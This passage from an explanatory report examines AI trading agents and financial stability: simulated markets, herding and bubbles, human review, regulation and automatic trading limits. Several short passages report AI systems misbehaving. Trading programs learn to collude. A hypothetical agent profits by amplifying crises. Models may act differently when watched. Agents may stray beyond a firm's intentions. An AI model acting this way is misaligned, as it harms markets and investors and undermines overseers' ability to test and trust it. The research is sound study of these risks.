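The first term shrinks as the number of traders grows, but the second stays the same. In the data of Ross and colleagues, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, which implies an average correlation of just under one half. The variance of the average is about 0.011 with ten such traders and still about 0.010 with a thousand. With a thousand independent traders, it would be 0.00002.

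Some of the remainders are sensible reactions to a trend or to an analyst's view rather than mistakes, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Weaker models may also give more erratic answers, and random variation lowers a correlation, so part of the pattern could reflect better models answering more consistently rather than reasoning more alike. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the statistical tests make the evidence look stronger than it is.

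The finding about providers is weaker still. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a provider, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The experiment gives fairly good reason to think that capable models share tendencies beyond a common view of value, but little evidence on whether firms could avoid the problem by buying from different companies.

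In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) mathematically derive a minimum level of risk that remains however many agents are added, if all of them run on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other products build on). In their theory, agents that defer to one another more when markets are under stress can also start to move together without an outside shock. The paper's numbers are only illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the financial system should limit its dependence on any single model before problems occur.

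If capable models from different companies react alike anyway, as Ross and colleagues argue, having firms use different models will help less than expected. It would still limit some failures, such as a faulty update to one company's model, which would affect only the firms that use that model.

### When shared reactions help and when they harm

Ross and colleagues also put models into a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after about a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after another third. The traders were copies of one language model, mixed in varying proportions with "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. Each copy received the current price, recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and an imperfect estimate of the true value.

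As language models replaced noise traders, the average distance between the price and the true value fell steadily. In markets with only AI traders, that distance ranged from 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on any gap between price and value, to 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded most cautiously. Agreement among the agents helped in these runs because what they agreed on was roughly correct.

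The paper's abstract describes this as a reduction in "market-level risk", which is too broad. Prices became more accurate, but in a later experiment with neutral market commentary they also became more volatile as the share of AI traders rose. Some of that volatility may come from prices moving quickly to a new value, as they should in a good market. But a sharp move can be costly for a borrower whose lender can sell the position when the price dips, even if the price ends up right.

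The researchers then gave every agent, in every round, eight pieces of commentary claiming that the displayed estimate of value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With neutral commentary, all the models' trades had pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, the share fell to 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders, which ignore the news and so cannot be misled by it.

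This is a severe test because all eight comments agreed, appeared in every round, and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. The result therefore measures obedience to bad instructions as well as errors of judgment. The test had no human comparison group, and people might also have sold, as traders did after the false Associated Press alert in 2013.

Each market in the simulation contained copies of a single model, so the simulation did not test the effect of similarity between different companies' models. It also does not confirm that more capable models do more damage. It included only three models, and although the most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the wrong direction most often, the false commentary raised volatility less in its markets than in the others.

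False information can also reach a model through price data. Hall cited experiments in which imperceptible changes to an image of a panda made a neural network classify it as a gibbon with high confidence. A tiny accidental or malicious change in market prices might likewise turn a trading model's "buy" into a "strong sell", and a supervisor would have trouble telling whether the model had made an error or detected a real signal. If many firms used that model, the same small change could affect them all.

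### Whether models follow the crowd

Economists say that investors are "herding" when they ignore their own information and copy others, which is narrower than correlated behaviour. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models herd by repeating a 2009 laboratory experiment originally run on 32 financial professionals. Each participant received a private hint, a colour, about whether an asset was worth a lot or a little, and could see what earlier participants had done. Hansen and Lee gave four models nearly the same instructions as the professionals and averaged the results.

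Across several versions of the experiment, the models acted on their private hint 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Information cascades, in which traders follow earlier trades and disregard their own hint, accounted for 0 to 9 percent of the models' decisions and about 20 percent of people's. When the models did disregard their hint, they traded against the trend.

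The models relied too heavily on their private hints. Earlier trades reveal something about other people's information, so copying them is sometimes the most profitable choice. Hansen and Lee therefore added guidance on how to maximize profit, as a firm adapting a model for trading probably would. The models then disregarded their private hints when that was more profitable, but they still tended not to follow the crowd.

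These results fit with those of Ross and colleagues better than it first appears. In the herding experiment, each participant got its own hint, but real trading agents may all read the same company announcement within a second of its release. Each could ignore the others' trades, act only on its own reading, and still sell at the same moment as the others. Hansen and Lee explicitly set this risk aside, so their findings ease the fear that AI agents will sell because other agents are selling, but do not rule out a sell-off in which the agents act independently.

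One of their variations shows how such a sell-off could start. When green stood for a probable high value and red for a probable low one, the models did about as well as with neutral colours. When the researchers swapped the meanings, the models made very few rational decisions, although the instructions were just as clear. The models had evidently picked up the human habit of treating green as good and red as bad. Several models that learn the same habit from the same human writing could plausibly make the same mistakes.

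### Bubbles in simulated markets

Two studies from April 2026 examined whether AI traders create bubbles by driving an asset's price far above its value. A bubble usually ends in an ordinary crash rather than a flash crash, but it can leave many investors holding the same overpriced asset with a reason to sell it.

Saxena and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which six participants advise pension funds by forecasting an asset's price over 50 periods. The market price depends on the forecasts:

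price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's true value. If all six forecast 200, the price is about 193, so a shared forecast far above the true value nearly comes true. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the true value, for at least three periods. They tested 15 models, at first with all six participants running the same one.

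| Participants | Result |
|---|---|
| o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B | A bubble in every run |
| Qwen3-32B | A bubble in 40% of runs |
| Seven others, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini | No bubbles, but mostly biased forecasts |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | Prices at or very near the true value |
| People, in the original experiment | A bubble in five of six groups |

The tendency to form bubbles did not rise or fall steadily with capability. Weaker models tended not to spot an accelerating trend, and the best ones worked out the true value. Models in between could project a rising price steeply upwards but did not anchor their forecasts to the true value. Qwen3-14B formed bubbles with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, but not with it switched off.

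Mixing different models did not prevent bubbles, although the argument about similar models suggests a mixture would be safer. The researchers ran a market of six different models 50 times, and bubbles appeared in about half the runs, sometimes after a long calm period. Only two of the six models had formed bubbles on their own. Models that had priced the asset correctly among copies of themselves stopped forecasting the true value once others pushed the price up, because a forecast of 60 earns nothing when the price is 400.

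An agent that trades successfully can make the market as a whole less stable. In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, Gemini 3 Flash began to forecast the other participants' forecasts and earned an average of 536 points a period. GPT-5 Mini, in the same position, blended the trend with the true value and earned an average of 320. Bubbles rose and burst faster when Gemini was in the market, and more slowly when GPT-5 Mini was.

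*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models as traders. Twenty copies of a model submitted bids and offers over 20 rounds for an asset worth a constant 14, and the market set one price per round. With DeepSeek V3, the price was almost exactly right. With Llama 3.1 70B, it was typically about 11 away from the true value, but with the next version, Llama 3.3 70B, it was almost exactly right. When the researchers mixed two models in equal numbers, the pricing error was often between those of the two models on their own, but some mixtures were about as bad as the worse model.

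On average, the agents expected recent price rises to continue, as human investors often do. They also acted on their forecasts much more consistently than human investors, who often keep the same holdings after their forecasts change. During bubbles, the agents' written reasoning more often included plans to buy an overpriced asset and resell it later.

Ouyang and Sui made bubbles larger or smaller by changing the agents' instructions, and they suggest that regulators might require stabilizing instructions in commercial trading systems. In their experiment, however, the stabilizing instructions directed agents towards a known and constant value, which nobody can supply for a real share. A required instruction would also give all agents one more thing in common, so an error in it would affect them all.

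Both studies count against the simplest form of the argument, because the models differed greatly and some mixtures were less stable than uniform groups of good models. However, Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture of six different models, and other combinations might behave differently. All three of their accurate models also showed some sign of having learned about the original experiment or its result from their training data. The researchers doubt that this explains the main findings, since no model had learned how high the bubbles rose and none reproduced the human results exactly. But a model that recognizes a famous bubble experiment may trade more cautiously than it would in a real market.

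### Coordination without agreement

Learning programs can also coordinate without sharing a design or exchanging messages. For example, two traders might both know that a share priced at $10 is worth $11. In a simplified market, the price rises by one cent for every 100 shares they buy between them, and both pay the final price. If each buys 2,500 shares, the price is $10.50 and each makes $1,250. If one buys 3,750 instead, that trader makes about $1,406 and the other makes about $938. If both try to gain this way, they settle at about 3,333 shares each, and each makes only about $1,111.

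In a single round, each trader has a reason to buy more than 2,500. If they trade repeatedly, holding back can be more profitable, provided that buying more leads to retaliation. In a price-trigger strategy, a trader holds back as long as the price suggests that others are doing so too, and otherwise trades aggressively for a while. Neither trader needs to know who the other is to use this strategy.

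In a 2024 paper, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that self-interested trading programs can learn to collude by trial and error, without being told to. According to Hall's summary of the results, AI speculators with good information earned almost as much in some simulated markets as a full cartel would have. When prices contained little random noise, the programs learned price-trigger strategies. When noise was high, they became overly cautious about trading, which also kept profits high.

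Learned collusion of this kind does not cause a crash by itself. In the invented example, the price reaches about $10.67 when the traders compete but only $10.50 when they hold back, so collusion makes the price a less accurate guide to what the share is worth. Hall reported that collusion in the simulations made prices less informative and reduced liquidity, which would make any later sell-off worse.

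Hall's greater concern was a system that profits from instability. "Flo", the second imaginary agent in the speech, tries to predict what other traders will do and largely ignores what assets are worth. It might learn that the best profits come in a crisis, and then act to make any shock larger. Its behaviour on ordinary days would not reveal this. Market abuse rules already prohibit people from doing this, and Hall suggested training agents on those rules, then testing whether they had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught.

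Research published in October 2026 suggests one way AI models might make market crashes more likely. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes work by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In this strategy, which is much older than AI, a speculator buys early, lets these investors push the price up, and sells to them before it falls. A program has to plan ahead to do this, because the first purchase is profitable only through the later sale. Ouyang and Sui's agents expected rising prices to keep rising, so language models might be victims as well as manipulators.

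In November Hall warned again that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The evidence for collusion still comes only from simulations. Programs that learn to collude by trial and error need many rounds against rivals who behave fairly consistently. Real markets are less consistent because firms enter and leave and strategies change, and a trader who holds back may lose the profit to a newcomer.

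### Project Logos and the limits of simulation

Central banks have begun to run their own experiments. In a letter published in April 2026, Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank of England was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. She described simulations and international work on how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding. Insurance Journal reported the letter in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

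The main public example is Project Logos, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will place language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated. In June the BIS listed the project as ongoing and gave no results. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, the partners are also considering what officials could do about herding, including whether they need a way to halt trading across a whole market.

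Project Logos can compare language models with the simpler programs they might replace, which most other market simulations do not do. Even if it finds that language models act alike, this will not necessarily show that they cause crashes. That depends on whether enough buyers remain when the models sell, which the published experiments hardly examine. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, a market maker always quoted prices with a spread of 0.5 percent, regardless of conditions. Saxena and colleagues used a formula instead of an order book. Ouyang and Sui prohibited borrowing, so falling prices could not force an agent to sell.

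The best evidence that simultaneous selling can overwhelm a market still comes from the crashes of 2010 and 2025, and does not depend on AI. The experiments make it plausible that AI agents could sell at the same time under some conditions, especially when they all receive the same false information. They do not show how often this would happen, or whether it would happen more often than with the people and programs that trade today.

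The results also go out of date quickly. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that the length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and perhaps faster since. A single update turned Llama from one of the worst models in Ouyang and Sui's market into one of the best. Firms that use such agents will probably also train them further on their own data and give them different goals, which could make the agents less alike than the off-the-shelf models in these tests.

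Testing may change how a model behaves. 信報財經新聞 reported that Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who act differently when someone is watching. A model that treats a simulated market as a test might trade more sensibly there than with a client's money.

Trials with real money avoid some of these problems. The company Nof1 described one in October 2025, cited by Saxena and colleagues, in which six leading language models received the same instructions and $10,000 each to trade on their own in real markets. The combined $60,000 is enough to observe how the models trade, but far too little to test what happens to prices when they all sell.

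## What human approval and supervision can catch

Firms and regulators often respond to such concerns by promising that a person will stay involved. That person may have any of four jobs, each with different requirements.

| Job | Time needed | Information needed | Competence and authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough to judge every case before it becomes urgent | The evidence behind the proposal, including evidence against it | Able to judge the case without the system, and free to refuse |
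| Watching and intervening | Enough to notice, understand and stop a fault before it does serious harm | A live view of orders and positions beside their limits | Able to tell a fault from an unusual market, and allowed to stop the system without asking |
| Setting limits in advance | Days or weeks | Test results, past behaviour and how much the firm can afford to lose | Able to understand both system and market, with power to impose limits that traders cannot lift |
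| Answering for the result | None at the moment of decision | Records of what happened | Control over design, staffing and budget before anything went wrong |

A fund with an AI trading agent might use all four. A portfolio manager approves every sale above $1 million, a trader watches the smaller ones, a risk committee decides how much the agent may lose in a day, and a named executive answers to the regulator.

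If one requirement is missing, the others may not help. In 2022, a Citigroup trader had the authority to dismiss hundreds of alerts but saw only the first 18 lines of them. A junior reviewer may have the time and the evidence but have little to gain from repeatedly refusing trades that a profitable system proposes. FMSB wants each AI system that deals with the market to have one owner for its code and another for its business use. It also wants the people responsible to have alerts and a working way to intervene.

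Ramasamy proposed stricter conditions in an individual comment on draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators. Under the proposal, a reviewer should see what the system did not consider, be able to retrace the decision from the original evidence, and have a workload that leaves time to intervene.

### When there is time to approve

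A person can approve an action beforehand only if the decision can wait longer than the review takes. If a case spends *q* minutes in a queue, the review takes *r* minutes, and the decision can wait *d* minutes, the condition is

*q* + *r* < *d*.

A person has ample time to review a benefit claim that an agency must settle within three weeks. No reviewer, however good, can approve a market maker's quote in time, because it may be out of date in a thousandth of a second. There could be time to review an AI agent's plan to sell a holding over an afternoon, but the market keeps moving during the review. For example, if an agent proposes to buy at $10.00 and the price is $10.06 when the reviewer agrees, the approved trade is no longer available. The reviewer can attach a maximum price to the approval, which is a small step towards setting limits in advance.

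When a person only monitors a system, it keeps acting while they work out what is wrong. At Knight Capital, people had about 45 minutes to act, and losses ran at roughly $10 million a minute. If they had taken two minutes to notice a problem, five to find the fault and one to stop the router, the firm would still have lost about $80 million.

Approval can also fail when there are too many decisions to review. Suppose a firm's system places 5,000 orders a day and a careful review takes 90 seconds. Reviewing them all takes 125 hours. The main American stock exchanges are open for six and a half hours, so the firm needs at least 20 people working without breaks. If 1,000 of the orders arrive in the last half hour, it needs 50 reviewers to clear them before the close. If the firm assigns only two people, they have about nine seconds per order over the full day, not much better than the medical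 reviewers who approve an insurer's denials in seconds.

The firm could check a random 2 percent of the orders, which takes two and a half hours. If 250 of the day's orders share a fault, the sample will almost certainly include at least one, and staff can search for the rest. If only 50 do, the sample has a 36 percent chance of missing them all. A single disastrous order has a 98 percent chance of going unreviewed. Sampling is a good way to learn how often a system makes common mistakes, but it will rarely stop an uncommon one.

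A firm that reviews only orders above $1 million would catch a typing error like Citigroup's but miss a mistaken $5 million sale that a program has already split into 500 orders of $10,000. The firm can catch many such errors by also applying the threshold to the original instruction and to the running total of orders.

The system can also refer a case to a person when its own confidence is low. Shankar, who also responded to the FSB's draft, objected that the draft does not address whether oversight is independent of the system it oversees. A model that treats a false news report as true may be very confident, and would then not refer the case.

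None of these methods catches correlated behaviour, because each fund's reviewer sees only that fund's orders.

### Whether reviewers notice errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, either by missing problems it does not report or by following its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer that monitored the instruments. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the computer gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases, even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

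Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80 percent of images correctly and the most experienced group 82 percent. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 and 46 percent, so even the most experienced specialists, doing their normal kind of work, misclassified more than half the images.

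Chatbots have a similar effect on ordinary reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people logic puzzles and an AI assistant they could consult, and secretly varied whether its answers were right. These people were 25 percentage points more accurate than people with no assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Immediate feedback and payment for correct answers improved results but did not remove the difference.

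The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Requiring people to correct the errors they flagged, rather than only flag them, made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A trading firm may get the same result if its reviewers must write an explanation to refuse an order but only click once to approve it. Participants in the study who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who favoured it.

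Errors were fairly common in these experiments but may be rare in a working system, which would make reviewing harder. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 daily orders are faulty, and reviewers catch 6 of them but also wrongly refuse 1 percent of the good orders. They then refuse about 56 orders, of which 50 were fine. Traders will complain, with good reason, about nearly all the refusals, and the reviewers will learn to refuse fewer orders.

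*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, a fairly small effect. The combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, because people overruled the AI when it was right as well as when it was wrong.

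That finding is a problem for anyone who plans to have people approve the decisions of a system that performs better than they do. But it is less damaging to oversight than it sounds, because the experiments mostly measured average accuracy. A trading firm may gladly accept slightly worse trades on average if its reviewer prevents one ruinous order a year, and hardly any experiments run long enough to measure that benefit.

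In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit the justification and evidence to public review.

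The demand for evidence is reasonable and would suit banks too. But the experiments do not show that review is worthless. Even the least experienced radiologists got a fifth of the misleading cases right. That is better than having no check at all, provided that nobody removes another safeguard because of it.

Reviewers may also become less capable over time. In its response to the FSB, the AI Standards Lab argued that staff who rely on AI will lose the skills to oversee it or take over when it fails. It cited a study in which people reported less mental effort when using generative AI, and another in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. The worry is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because neither study followed professional traders or reviewers.

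### What improves review

Training helps most when it includes failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants see an automated aid fail while they were learning to use it. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly than those only told that it could fail. The experiment had just 24 participants, and checking more did not guarantee catching the error.

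General training in AI seems to help less. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others.

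Reviewers can also record their own judgment before they see the system's. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed cases with 75 percent accuracy using conventional resources, 82 percent when they formed their own opinion before consulting an AI system, and 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first. The order made little difference to accuracy, probably because the AI was usually right. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who committed to a judgment first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. An independent first judgment is therefore most useful where the system makes mistakes that a person can recognize. It also takes longer, which makes the time condition harder to meet.

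Selective referral has the best evidence, from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray, as is normal. In the AI group, a program scored each X-ray for risk, and two radiologists read those with the highest scores while one read the rest. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening has often missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, so fewer readings had not led to more of these cancers.

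A trading firm could apply the same principle by sending unusual orders to two reviewers and ordinary ones to one. But in Sweden a person still looked at every image, so a firm that lets ordinary orders through without review takes a larger risk. The Swedish researchers could also find out later who had cancer, whereas the firm may never learn whether an order it refused would have been a good one.

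A firm can measure how often its reviewers miss faults. In its draft, the FSB suggested investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. But a 99.9 percent approval rate could mean either that the reviewer is not reading the recommendations or that the agent is very good. Airport security tests its screeners with software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag and records whether the screener reacts. A trading firm could similarly plant faulty orders and block them from reaching the market. If it planted 50 a month and its reviewers caught 30, it would know that they miss about 40 percent of faults of that kind.

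### Blame without control

When review fails, the reviewer is the obvious person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organization behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

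One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but the airline and the designers had created a job in which people mostly watched a machine and took over only after something had gone wrong.

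The two reviewers with nine seconds per order are in a similar position. If a ruinous order gets through, the record will show that one of them approved it, but it may not show who decided to hire two reviewers instead of 20. Elish's argument implies that people should be held responsible for what they control, so an investigator should ask who set the workload and the limits as well as who clicked "approve". A reviewer who ignored an obvious warning is still responsible, and the prospect of blame does make some people more careful.

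### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

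The EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, emergency triage of patients and safety components in the supply of electricity, but not algorithmic trading. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

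Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, but people can usually still ask for human intervention and contest the result. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, an organization cannot avoid the rule by adding a token human step, because the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A refused loan or benefit would often qualify as a decision about an individual, but an order to sell shares rarely would.

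The EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. Having an employee at the end of the process therefore does not make a decision human if they nearly always follow the score.

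Britain changed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and organizations judging this must consider how far they relied on profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics. The Act made this test explicit, but it also lets organizations take solely automated decisions more freely unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. They must still inform the person and let them contest the decision and have a human review it.

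None of these laws sets a minimum review time or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organization can therefore train its reviewers, give them authority and document both without testing whether they find mistakes.

### What supervisors proposed in 2026

Financial supervisors moved away during much of 2026 from the idea that a person should approve every action an AI agent takes. Breeden of the Bank of England told central bankers in June that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden added that the existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed. Seers (2026) of Reuters described this as a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing framework could handle AI.

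Banks and insurers had made a similar case at three meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), participants said that agents challenge the whole concept of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a June discussion by the AI Consortium, a group of industry and academic experts that the Bank and the FCA convene. Members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, though it may not be practical everywhere.

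Consortium members suggested wargaming, in which staff simulate bad outcomes and see how a system responds to unfamiliar data. They also discussed execution boundaries, controls that separate a language model's reasoning from the actions that ordinary software carries out. For example, the model might propose any trade, while a program it cannot alter blocks those above a set size. One Consortium workshop proposed that firms decide in advance which signals would reveal each type of failure, what minimum evidence staff would need to diagnose it, and which controls would contain it.

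Many of these suggestions came from firms that would save money if they needed fewer reviewers, which is a reason for caution. However, the workload figures support the main point.

American supervisors left more of the choice to firms. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers, listed AI agents acting without human approval as a risk. It suggested that firms consider where to place a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, had already listed insufficient oversight and over-reliance on AI as risks in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025).

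Some officials questioned human review even for systems that only generate text. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important. The article reports a warning that checking individual outputs is not enough, and that firms must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they did before they used AI. This avoids part of Elish's problem, because the person who answers for the process can also change it.

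The FSB's draft of June 2026 set out the alternatives in the most detail. It reserved human approval of every decision for cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. For highly autonomous agents, it described a "human in command" who decides how much autonomy the system gets and sets its guardrails. It also covered kill switches and a right for customers to appeal. For agents that handle money, it suggested measures such as requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value and giving the agents no direct access to payment systems.

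The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains the draft's reasoning that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. If each of 300 steps had a one in 1,000 chance of error, about 26 percent of tasks would contain at least one error, and a person who saw only the final proposal might miss it. According to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the draft also warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff knowing or being able to intervene quickly. The FSB therefore expected firms to use other AI systems to monitor agents and alert people when something looked wrong.

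An AI monitor can read every step without tiring, but it may miss the same problems as the agent. Ross and colleagues found that capable models tend to react alike, so a second model may be misled by the same news story as the first. Shankar's test of independence applies here too. A fixed daily loss limit is much cruder than an AI monitor, but a misleading news story cannot change it.

The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, called for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and for clear, risk-based triggers that determine when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). This is compatible with Breeden's position, because Breeden rejected approval of all actions and the FSB wants approval of only some. How well this works depends on the triggers, which firms will largely choose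 themselves. A trigger based only on the size of each order would miss the $5 million sale split into 500 pieces.

The FSB also dropped the draft's recommendation that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It explained that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A manager who has watched an employee handle 1,000 trades sensibly can guess fairly well how that employee will handle an unusual one. The manager can infer less from the same record for an AI agent, which may fail on a case that any person would find easy.

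Most of these proposals concern a single firm and its systems. Breeden argued that supervisors also need to know whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do. Besides simulations, she raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

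## Automatic limits, trading halts and kill switches

The market-wide guardrails Breeden raised would add to existing automatic controls, which act much faster than a person can read an alert. The controls nearest the trading program check each order before it leaves the firm. Others track a firm's or customer's total activity so far, and the outermost ones stop trading in one security or a whole market, whoever sent the orders.

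| Control | What triggers it | Who sets the threshold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or value limit | An order for too many shares or too much money | The trading firm, and separately its broker | A large order split into small ones |
| Price limit, or collar | An order priced too far from the current price | The firm and its broker | A price that slips a little with every order |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders in a set time | The firm, and often the exchange | A slow program that trades badly |
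| Position limit | Holdings or short sales above a set amount | The firm and its broker | Repeated buying high and selling low, which leaves no large position |
| Loss limit | A loss of a set size | The firm | Harm to other investors, and losses hidden by a wrong price |
| Kill switch | A person's command, or a breach of another limit | The firm | Trades that have already happened |
| Price band and pause | The best bid or offer reaches the edge of the band | The exchanges, with the SEC's approval | A slide too slow to reach the edge |
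| Market-wide halt | A large one-day fall in a share index | The exchanges, with the SEC's approval | A crash in a few shares or in another kind of asset |

The last two rows describe the United States. In the EU, each trading venue sets out its own way of managing volatility under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017).

### Limits at the firm and its broker

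The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It covers any broker that trades directly on an exchange or lets customers trade through its connection. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires the broker to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have an abnormal price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial limits under its exclusive control, so a customer such as a hedge fund cannot raise its own limit. Each year the broker must review the controls, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

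The rule contains no dollar amounts. SEC staff said in 2014 that choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment" and offered no further guidance, according to a summary on Mondaq. A broker that earns commission on every trade has some reason to set its thresholds high. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router malfunctioned in 2012, but Knight's position limit was not connected to any control that could stop its orders.

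The EU's equivalent, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more detailed. Usually called RTS 6, it requires firms that use algorithmic trading to check every order against limits on price, value, volume and number of messages. Firms must also have an execution throttle, which disables a trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on. A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, for that one trade, after the risk department has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

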